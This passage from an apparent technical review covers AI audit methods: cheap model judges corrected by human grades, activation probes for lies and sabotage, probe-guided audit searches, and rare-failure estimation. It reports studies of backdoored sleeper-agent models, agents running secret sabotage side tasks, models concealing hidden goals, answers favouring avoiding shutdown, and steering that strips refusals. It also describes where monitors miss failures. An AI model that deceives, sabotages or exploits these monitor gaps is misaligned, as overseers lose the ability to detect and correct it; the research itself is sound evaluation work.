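In the Chatbot Arena experiment with 1,000 prompts and 50 careful scores, the correction caused about 90% of the variance, so K/E was (0.9 × 50)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.45. The price ratio c/C was about 0.064, so the best ratio of careful to cheap scores was √0.064 × √0.45, or 17%. Under this rule, 1,000 prompts should have about 170 careful scores, so 50 was too few.

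A quick way to check a plan is to compare the correction's share of the variance with the careful grades' share of the spending, since the two are equal at the best allocation. In this experiment the shares were 90% and 44%, so the next dollar should have gone to careful grades. But by the same formula, spending the same money on about 490 prompts and 83 careful grades would have reduced the standard error by only 13%.

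In an audit, getting a cheap grade also means paying to generate the conversation, unless the transcript already exists. In the worked example, a new conversation graded by a half-price judge costs about $0.91, and a human grade adds about $38. The table applies the square-root rule to judges A and B, using PPI with a weight of 1 and a failure rate of 7%.

| Use of $10,000 | Conversations with only a cheap grade | Conversations with a human grade | Standard error |
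|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 0 | 255 | 1.6 points |
| Judge A plus human grades | 1,870 | 212 | 1.8 points |
| Judge B plus human grades | 2,770 | 191 | 1.0 points |

With judge A at a weight of 1, the evaluator would do better to spend the whole budget on human grading. Using the best weight instead lowers judge A's standard error to about 1.4 points, which makes it worth keeping. A pilot in which humans and the cheap judge grade the same 50 to 100 transcripts will usually show whether that judge is more like A or B.

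### Choosing among several cheap judges

Evaluators can often choose between several judges: a small model, a large one, and a large one that reasons for longer. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) extends PPI to this case with a method called MultiPPI. The method first estimates how strongly the judges' grades correlate, using a set of items that every judge, including the careful one, has graded. It then optimises how many more items to send to each judge or combination of judges, and how much weight to give each result.

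One possible plan is a cascade in which the small judge grades thousands of transcripts, the large judge grades a few hundred of the same kind to correct the small judge's errors, and people grade fewer still to correct the large judge's. If the evaluator misjudges the correlations between their grades, the estimate becomes less precise, but the only systematic error this adds is a small one from using the same careful grades twice.

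Cowen-Breen and colleagues ran three experiments with 250 careful grades each:

- They estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred one of two older models to the other, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as cheap judges.
- They estimated the share of correct solutions in ProcessBench, a set of worked maths problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words of reasoning.
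- They estimated how often model-written biographies of 524 computer scientists agreed with known facts, with copies of a small Gemini model debating each case.

MultiPPI had a lower error than careful grades alone, PPI++ with any single judge, and PPI++ with all the judges, at every budget tested. With a small budget it relied mostly on the cheapest judge, and it used more expensive ones as the budget grew. In the biography experiment, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 94% of the time at the largest budgets, because 250 careful grades were slightly too few for so many cheap ones.

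The more expensive judge was not always worth the money. On the Chatbot Arena data, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts correlated no better with people's verdicts than Flash's did, so using Pro alone was never the best choice. In the maths experiment, longer reasoning made the judge more accurate but did not generally reduce its systematic bias. PPI removes that bias, so an evaluator who plans to use it should choose a judge by its price and its correlation with careful grades, not by how close its raw scores are to the truth.

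### Repeating judge calls where scores vary

Averaging several scores from the same judge reduces the noise in its grades, and some transcripts need more repeats than others.

Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, try to minimize the largest error on any single item. The best plan gives each item a number of judge calls proportional to the variance of its scores. Suppose one transcript's scores have a variance of 4, another's have a variance of 1, and the evaluator can make ten calls. Splitting the calls evenly gives average scores with variances of 0.8 and 0.2, while giving eight to the first transcript and two to the second makes both variances 0.5. The score variances aren't known in advance, so the method first scores every item the same number of times. It then gives each further call to the item with the highest estimated variance divided by the number of calls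 it has already received, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimate.

Saha and colleagues tested the adaptive method on 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Two small models had scored each reply 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew from those scores. With 50,000 calls, the largest error was 16 to 36% lower than when the calls were split equally among the replies. Saha and colleagues conclude that the method needs about half as many calls for the same error, but their results support this in only four of the eight combinations of model and quality. In the other four, 50,000 adaptive calls gave a larger error than 100,000 equally split calls.

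Few audits could use the method as tested, because it made 20 calls per reply in the initial equal round, while an audit might score each transcript once or three times. The length of that round depends on a setting that the researchers tuned on the same experiments. A poor choice of setting removed the method's advantage at 50,000 calls.

Repeated calls also do little to make an average over many transcripts more precise. If a judge's two scores for the same transcript correlate at 0.75 to 0.85, as Anthropic found for Petri, noise makes up 15 to 25% of the variance between scores. Removing all of it would reduce the standard error of the average by only 8 to 13%. Repeated calls are more useful when the evaluator needs a reliable verdict on each transcript.

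An evaluator with several judges also has to choose which one to call again. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, show that each item should go to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. Suppose one judge costs one cent per call and has a variance of 4 on some transcript, while another costs five cents and has a variance of 1. The first is the better choice, because a dollar buys 100 of its calls, whose average has a variance of 0.04, but only 20 calls to the second, whose average has a variance of 0.05. On artificial data and resampled HelpSteer2 scores, their method was more accurate than dividing the calls equally.

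The rule assumes that every judge is right on average. If that is false, the rule can pick the worst judge, because a judge that gives every transcript the same score has no variance. Lee and colleagues suggest that the assumption may be roughly true after calibration. Both methods define the "true" score as the average the judge would give over unlimited calls, so the evaluator can't find or correct a bias through repeated calls alone and still needs careful grades.

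### Why careful grading has to continue

Even after a judge has agreed with people for several audits, it is a mistake to stop paying for human grades. A result about ranking models helps explain why. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied websites like Chatbot Arena, which show a user two models' answers and ask which is better. The site can choose to show some pairs of models more often, such as those that are close in the ranking or cheap to run. A model judge predicts people's preferences for prompts that nobody rated.

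The PP-Rank method corrects the judge's predictions with the human votes. It divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair, so that popular pairs don't dominate the ranking. Rarely shown pairs therefore make the ranking less precise. If the site shows a pair with a probability of 1%, each vote on it is multiplied by 100, and so is the vote's random error.

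Sargent and colleagues prove that the site can let random selection of pairs fade to zero only if the judge predicts people perfectly. With an imperfect judge, it must show every pair at some minimum rate, or the error will no longer shrink at the usual speed as votes accumulate. A better judge lowers that minimum but doesn't remove it. In simulations with artificial data, using the judge to reduce random selection cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. On real prompts and replies from the UltraFeedback-Extended dataset, the method also gave narrower intervals than human votes alone.

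The proof is about choosing which models to compare, not grading audit transcripts, but PPI has a similar limit. Judge B's difference from the careful judge has a variance of 0.015, so the correction has a standard error of 0.9 points with 200 careful grades and 2.7 points with 20. With no careful grades, there is no correction, and the evaluator would have to assume that the judge's past error still applies, even though the target is new and the supplier may have updated the judge.

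Each audit therefore needs its own random sample of carefully graded transcripts. The sample should include kinds of transcript the judge has graded reliably so far, including those it didn't flag. If people read only the transcripts where the judge seems uncertain, they will never find the failures it confidently misses.

### Checking one cheap label against another

When careful grades are too expensive, evaluators sometimes validate a judge against another cheap source of labels, such as a search for refusal phrases or a second model. High agreement doesn't establish that the judge is accurate, because both may rely on the same superficial evidence.

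Weon and Kang (2026), in *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans*, give an example from a test of refusals. Two models were asked about the best way to steal a car. One began "I cannot provide instructions", and the other began by describing its thinking process. A score of how much the openings differed put the pair at the maximum distance. A keyword search of the same openings also showed a difference, detecting a refusal in only one. A judge that read both complete replies found that both models had refused.

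For a cleaner measurement, the researchers used HotpotQA, a set of questions with known answers. They kept the score, the proxy label, the task and the judge of correctness the same, and changed only how much of each reply was used to compute the score and the proxy label. The proxy label depended on whether the text of the correct answer appeared in that part of the reply.

When the score and the proxy label both used only the first 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher against the proxy label than against actual correctness, which it predicted no better than chance. Validation against the proxy label looked most convincing at this length, the shortest tested. With 120 characters or more, the gap in AUROC was at most 0.045.

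Weon and Kang propose recomputing the proxy label from text that was not used to compute the score. If a score based on the opening of a reply also predicts the label in the rest of the reply, shared wording in the opening can't fully explain their agreement. This check doesn't establish that the score measures the right thing, because the opening also predicts which words come later. On HotpotQA, a score based on the first 50 characters had an AUROC of 0.634 for whether the answer text appeared later, although it couldn't identify correct answers. Checking whether a score measures the right thing requires comparing it with careful grades.

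The same concern applies when the careful grader is another model. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 came from the same company and received identical instructions. The corrected intervals were reliable as estimates of GPT-5's scores. If both models overrate confident or flattering replies, the careful scores contain that error too, and calibrating against them won't remove it. An evaluator can check for this by having people grade a random sample of the strong model's verdicts, and can then correct the strong model in the same way as the cheap one.

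## Reading the model's activations

The judges described so far grade the text of a transcript. An evaluator with access to the target's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing that text, can sometimes compute a grade from them with one short formula.

### How an activation probe works

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations also reflect the text before it, because the layers combine information from earlier tokens.

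A linear activation probe multiplies each number in such a list by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer and w₁ to w_d are the weights. To find the weights, the evaluator runs labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest replies, through the target. The simplest method averages the activations of each group and uses the difference between the averages as the weights. Suppose the layer had only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for dishonest replies and (1, 2) for honest ones. Subtracting the honest average from the dishonest one gives weights of (2, −1), so the average dishonest reply scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5 and the average honest one scores 0. A new reply with activations (2.5, 1.5) scores 3.5, which is closer to the dishonest average. Logistic regression, another common method, searches for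 the weights that best predict the labels.

The evaluator also has to choose which layer to read and whether to score the last token or the average over the whole reply. They then flag replies that score above a threshold, such as the score that only 1% of harmless replies exceed.

Applying the probe takes almost no computation. A model with 27 billion parameters does roughly 27 billion multiplications for every token it writes, while the probe needs a few thousand per list, using numbers the target has already computed. If the software didn't save those numbers, the evaluator can feed the finished transcript back through the target, which takes much less computing time than generating it again.

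Even so, replacing the judge with a probe saves little money in an ordinary audit, because the judge accounted for only 14% of the total cost in the worked example. It saves more when the evaluator needs grades much more often than once per conversation, such as after every action an agent takes.

Developers can read the activations of their own models, and anyone with suitable hardware can read those of an open-weight model. Customers of a paid service normally receive only text. They can run the transcript through an open model and read that model's activations instead, as *AgentDecept* (2026) did when it replayed the work of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash. Those activations show how a different model processes the text, not what happened inside the target, so this method amounts to a judge that takes little compute.

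### Early results on planted behaviour and prompted lies

In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested activation probes on models that the company had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. The researchers calculated the probe's weights from only two short texts, in which an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They then applied the probe to the last token of each coding request, before the model had written anything. It separated the requests that would trigger the bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%.

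That result suggests a test that takes even less compute, in which the evaluator predicts how the target will behave without generating a reply. But the signal in these models was unusually strong. The best of 1,000 random sets of weights that the researchers tried reached an AUROC of 95.3%. They warned that the training that planted the behaviour may also have made it easy to detect, and that naturally arising misbehaviour might look different.

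Early in 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe to detect lies. They gave a model the same factual statements after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had received. They left out the end of each statement so that the probe couldn't just learn whether the statement was true. They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

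*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated this work and found that the published code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe was supposed to grade whole replies. Correcting this reduced the share of deceptive replies caught in a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have been too low, and would have flagged more than 1% of harmless replies.

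### Tests on other lies and newer models

A probe trained on one kind of lie may not detect another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) applied the 2025 method to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and on one dataset, in which models are pressured to contradict facts they have learned, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. They trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained less than 3%.

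Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although the researchers chose them after seeing the results. Probes trained and tested on separate parts of the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive replies, but probes trained on a different kind of lie often failed to find that information. An evaluator needs training examples that resemble the failures they are looking for.

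Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a prompt requested with lies that came from training. They told 31 open models to give false answers, and they trained 13 models to use a hidden belief, such as that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.5 for guessing. The 2025 type of probe had a median of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones. A new type, which reads the answer to "did you lie?", had medians of 0.81 and 0.65.

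Part of this drop came from the thresholds. Both probes still had a median AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models, so their scores carried some information, but a threshold set on ordinary replies no longer separated lies from honest answers. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such probes can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they might still contribute to a broader audit.

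More training data and more elaborate probes have improved on these results. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 sources. Some of the probes combined activations from several layers and many tokens. The researchers tested the probes on agents built from large open models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. In some runs, the agent had instructions to carry out a secret side task during its normal work. After each action, the researchers inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for, then compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no". This requires a little extra computation per action.

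The best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% on one set of agent tasks and 98.0% on another. The best model monitoring the agents from transcripts that left out their private reasoning reached 97.7% and 97.6%. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that threshold, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than Kimi K3 did as a monitor. The researchers set the threshold on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on new tasks.

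These agents sabotaged their work because the researchers told them to. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied a more natural behaviour, using politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely without being told to. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest. This test was somewhat easier than real use because it included only answers that a judge considered clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

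Results were more mixed on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of which came from Cooney and colleagues. The probe's AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five models and between 63% and 83% for the other three. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model gives to an answer that admits lying and one that denies it, did about as well. Its median AUROC was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. An evaluator who can obtain those probabilities should try this method first.

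One of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only when its system message described the user as an enterprise customer. At the same false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers and 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have the goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who never tried the enterprise setting would have missed the goal with or without a probe, so auditors who read activations still need to test varied scenarios.

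### Why a high AUROC can hide missed failures

Suppose 2% of harmless conversations score higher than every failure, and the other 98% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 1% catches no failures, because only harmless conversations score that high.

*AgentDecept* shows a milder version of this problem. Its probe for falsification by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the agent runs that contained falsification at a 2% false-alarm rate, and only 18.9% at a 1% rate. Those rates are per turn, so if false alarms were independent, a harmless ten-turn run would have an 18% chance of at least one at the 2% setting.

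An evaluator should ask what share of failures a probe catches at a stated false-alarm rate, and check whether that rate applies to turns or to whole conversations. When failures are rare, even a 1% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong. To estimate a failure rate from a random sample of conversations, the evaluator can treat the probe's scores as quick grades and correct them with careful ones, as with any other judge.

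### Value Probes: choosing which conversation to continue

An activation probe can also help find failures. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) treats an audit as a search through a tree of possible conversations. The auditor chooses each message and the target replies partly at random, so the conversation can branch at each point. In an ordinary Petri audit, the auditor follows one branch at a time and decides when to roll back.

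A good search needs an estimate of how promising an unfinished conversation is. Jao and Lampinen define its value as

V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × V(s′)

where s is the conversation so far, r(s) is a judge's score from 0 to 1 for the behaviour in the latest exchange, and s′ is the conversation one turn later. If the auditor tried several continuations, V(s′) is either their average value or the highest one. At the end of a branch the value is just the judge's score. The factor of 0.9, called the discount, gives less weight to behaviour that appears further in the future.

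Suppose the judge scores three successive turns 0, 0.2 and 0.8. Working backwards, we get a value of 0.8 for the third turn, 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92 for the second, and 0 + 0.9 × 0.92 ≈ 0.83 for the first. The target did nothing wrong in the first turn, but that turn gets a high value because it led to bad behaviour later.

A Value Probe is a linear probe trained on these values, computed for every turn of earlier audits. It predicts the value from the target's activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of the latest exchange. Each behaviour has its own probe. In a new audit, the probe estimates the value of each unfinished conversation without a call to a judge.

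The search keeps four conversations going. At each turn the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writes two possible next messages for each conversation. The target answers all eight, and only the four conversations with the highest estimated values continue. Over 12 turns this produces 96 replies. Jao and Lampinen tested 18 behaviours from Bloom's default list, including sycophancy and blackmail, on the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and ran ten audits for each combination of behaviour and model. For comparison, they ran Petri on the same scenarios and counted only what it found before it had used as many tokens as the search.

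The result of each audit was the highest score a judge gave to any reply. The table shows the averages over the 18 behaviours.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several branches, survivors chosen at random | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Several branches, ranked by probe (average continuation) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
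| Several branches, ranked by probe (best continuation) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several branches, ranked by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping several branches in the search. Even when it chose which branches to keep at random, the search beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on the other two. Ranking the branches by probe added another 0.06 to 0.10, calculated before rounding. An evaluator who can't read the target's activations can still run the branching search through a paid service and, based on these figures, would get roughly 60 to 80% of the total gain.

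The probe ranked branches about as well as a strong judge, Opus 4.8, which forecast how each of the 96 candidate conversations would develop. The researchers took the median of three forecasts for each conversation, which required 288 extra calls per audit. Four of the six comparisons between a probe and this judge showed no clear difference. The judge did better in one of the other two and the probe in the other, each by 0.05. If every call read 5,000 tokens and wrote 200, the 288 calls would cost about $7 at Opus 5.5's prices without caching, or seven times the cost of a whole conversation in the worked example.

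Training a probe requires examples of the behaviour, which are rare when the target is well behaved. Jao and Lampinen reused audits of the 4-billion-parameter model. They ran those transcripts through a larger target to obtain its activations, kept the original judge scores, and fitted a new probe. On the two larger Gemma 3 models, these probes did as well as those trained on the target's own audits, with average differences of about 0.01 or less. They also worked on the newer Gemma 4 31B, where the average peak was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random survivors. A developer could therefore prepare probes for a new model using only audits of an older one and the new model's activations.

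All these results measure whether a search can find a behaviour. A peak of 0.8 means that the search found at least one high-scoring reply among 96, after discarding the less promising conversations. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users would meet the same behaviour, which might be in one conversation in ten or one in 10,000. Peaks are also a poor basis for comparing models, because the models' ranking can depend on the search. The smallest Gemma had the lowest average peak with Petri and the highest with random survivors, although both differences were small compared with the uncertainty.

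### Errors that come from the training data

A Value Probe learns to predict a judge's scores, including the judge's mistakes. If the judge gives high scores to transcripts that merely discuss blackmail, the probe will direct the search towards such discussions. If the same judge then scores the final transcripts, the search would look successful even if it found no actual blackmail, so a person should read the highest-scoring transcripts.

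Jao and Lampinen recommend several checks for this problem. One is to remove the target's replies and have the judge score what remains. These scores should be near zero. Another is to train the probe on some scenarios and test it on others, so that it can't succeed by recognising a scenario. A third is to shuffle the behaviour labels between scenarios and retrain the probe. If it still predicts the shuffled labels well, it must be relying on superficial features.

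A probe can score well on held-out examples made in the same way as its training examples and still fail on examples made differently. Preliminary work for Value Probes compared four ways of making pairs of transcripts with and without a behaviour. When a separate model wrote the contrasting replies, probes had an AUROC of 0.94 on new pairs of the same kind but averaged 0.51 on the other three kinds, probably because they had learned to recognise the other model's style. Probes trained on small edits to the target's replies scored 0.66 on their own kind and 0.60 on the others. Training on an equal mixture of all four kinds gave the best average across them, at 0.72.

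Jao and Lampinen tested only Gemma models, so nobody yet knows whether audits of one company's model can be used to train useful probes for another's. Even if they can, the evaluator would need to fit new probe weights, because models differ in how many activations they have and what each one represents.

### Activations that shift during a conversation

A probe trained on short texts may give wrong answers late in a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They measured its performance with a margin, which for one question is

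score of the correct answer − score of the incorrect answer.

A positive margin means the probe ranks the two answers correctly. When a user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers, the margin became negative. The researchers then added such conversations to the training data, which should have produced a probe that tracks the truth and not just the expected answer.

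The new probe still failed in conversations where the model took on a role. In one, the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The probe ranked answers to general science questions correctly, as before, but reversed its ranking on questions about chakras. An evaluator who tested the probe only on general questions would not have noticed the reversal. The model's accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to zero, so a probe that looks for statements the model represents as false would have missed the false statements in this conversation.

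Replaying a conversation from another model had a similar effect, so the shift doesn't require the target to have written the earlier replies. When a script had the model argue both sides of a debate about its own consciousness, the scores flipped each time it switched sides. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence that the activations reflect the role the model is playing, not a lasting change in what it knows. Fictional stories had much less effect than conversations. The shift was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion one, so a test on a small model might not reveal the problem. The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, and doesn't show how often such reversals occur in ordinary audits.

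Harmless activity can also change activations enough to hide an attack. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, monitored six models during attacks spread over several turns. On one benchmark their method caught every attack, with an average false-alarm rate of 12%. On another, where only some steps were harmful, it caught 7 to 40% of attacks. Correcting for the drift in activations that normal work causes raised this to 60 to 85%.

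An evaluator can check for drift by comparing the probe's scores with careful grades, separately for early and late turns. The probe's training examples should also include conversations that match those in the audit in length, topic and kinds of role. If the probe is accurate at turn 3 but not at turn 25, the evaluator can still use it for short conversations and have a judge grade the later turns.

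## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a model misbehaves in one reply in a million, an audit of 1,000 replies has a 0.1% chance of containing even one case. But ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, 2026). At that volume, the same rate would produce about 2,500 cases a day.

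An audit of 1,000 replies that finds no failures rules out only rates above about 0.3%, 3,000 times the rate in question. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the evaluator would need about three million replies, which would cost $2.9 million if each required a full conversation like the one in the worked example. Replaying real traffic has the same limit. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's simulated deployments become less precise as the behaviour becomes rarer.

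Researchers have proposed two main ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from a sample of practical size. One extrapolates from the riskiest queries in an audit to the riskiest in a much larger set. The other uses an altered model that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration.

### Elicitation probability

Both methods give each query an *elicitation probability* instead of the usual pass or fail. This is the chance that one randomly sampled reply to the query shows the behaviour. If 3 in 1,000 replies would be harmful, the elicitation probability is 0.3%, and a test that samples only one reply would almost always record the query as safe.

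Many requests get a harmful reply only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT safety test. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 1.0% and 27%.

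### Forecasting the worst query

The first method comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Among n random queries, the highest elicitation probability is likely to be near p(n). An evaluator with 1,000 queries can estimate p(100) directly, but may need to know p(1,000,000).

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. According to extreme value theory, the maximum of many random draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. In that case, each fixed increase in a high score reduces the share of queries above it by a constant factor, so the logarithm of that share follows a straight line:

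ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. The evaluator fits the line to the ten highest scores. A standard choice is to treat the i-th highest of m scores as the level that a share i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a and p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))).

(Jones and colleagues print the first formula with the wrong sign before b.)

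Suppose that on the fitted line, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. Then a is −8.0 and b is −22.4. Every tenfold increase in n raises ψ by the same amount, and so multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. That factor is 3/4 here, because log₁₀ p goes from −4 to −3.

| Queries | log₁₀ p | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
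| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 5.4% |

The forecast is sensitive to the audit's highest scores. If the one-in-1,000 level were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million queries would be 15%.

The same line also gives the share of queries above a chosen threshold. In this example, about one query in 100 billion would produce the behaviour more than half the time. The evaluator can also estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once,

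1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_n).

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if no single query is very risky. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. They computed the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, which takes a single pass through the model and avoids sampling thousands of replies per query.

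They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast results for up to 90,000 others, or 500,000 when forecasting the chance of any failure. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors into factors, so 10 means a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, from 100 queries | 105 | 256 |
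| Highest elicitation probability, from 1,000 queries | 22 | 212 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, from 1,000 queries | 6 | 11,000 |
| Chance of any failure, from 1,000 queries | 19 | 333 |

An average error factor of 22 is still large. If the forecast were one failure a day, the true rate could easily be one every three weeks or 22 a day. But 72% of the extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, so a minority of very large errors raised the average. The forecasts from 1,000 queries were about as accurate for 90,000 queries as for 10,000. The extreme-value method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

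In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key word. The typical error factor fell to 1.5 for forecasts covering at most 10,000 queries, partly because the probabilities were higher, which leaves less room for error. If the true value is 50%, for example, a forecast can't be more than twice that.

They also tested whether ordinary instructions could lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. With 100,000 different system messages, the forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When no system message in the audit had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a developer would most need a forecast, the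 errors were 14 points for the forecast and 18 for the bell curve.

None of these tests extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude. A developer who has 1,000 audit queries and expects a billion queries in deployment would have to extrapolate by six.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on real user prompts from WildChat labelled "toxic". The behaviour they forecast was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for another 2,050 prompts, although the second set was only about eight times larger.

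They propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. An outside auditor can't retrain the target, though. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

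*Importance sampling* draws samples from a distribution in which a rare event is common, then weights each sample to recover the event's original probability. Angell and colleagues apply it to the target model's replies to a single query. They alter the target so that it misbehaves more often and call the altered version the proposal model.

Let t(x) be the probability that the target gives reply x, and s(x) the probability that the proposal gives it. Each is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. With k replies from the proposal, the estimated elicitation probability is

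(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × t(x)/s(x) over the k replies,

where h(x) is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. The ratio t(x)/s(x) is the weight. If the judge is right, the estimate equals the true probability on average, provided the proposal can produce every harmful reply that the target can.

Suppose the target has only two possible harmful replies, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000:

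| Reply | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Weight | Count in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 0.00008 | 0.3 | 0.000267 | 29 |
| Harmful reply B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 22 |
| All harmless replies | 0.9999 | 0.5 | | 49 |

The estimate is (29 × 0.000267 + 22 × 0.0001)/100 = 0.000099, close to the true value of 0.0001. A sample of 100 replies from the target itself would contain no harmful replies 99% of the time.

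Angell and colleagues build the proposal by *activation steering*, which changes a model's activations while it writes. To get harmful replies, they find the direction in which activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, then partly remove that direction from the activations, which makes the model less likely to refuse.

Two adjustments keep the weights from becoming extreme. One is to mix the proposal's next-token probabilities with the target's. The other is to sample only the first few tokens from the proposal and the rest from the target. Because the later tokens come from the target itself, they don't affect the weight. The researchers chose the settings using 10% of the requests.

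### Savings and accuracy

Most estimates from 1,000 proposal replies per request agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary replies. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. It was also at least as accurate as plain sampling for sycophancy and invented facts, which they tested on two models with 20 questions for each behavior.

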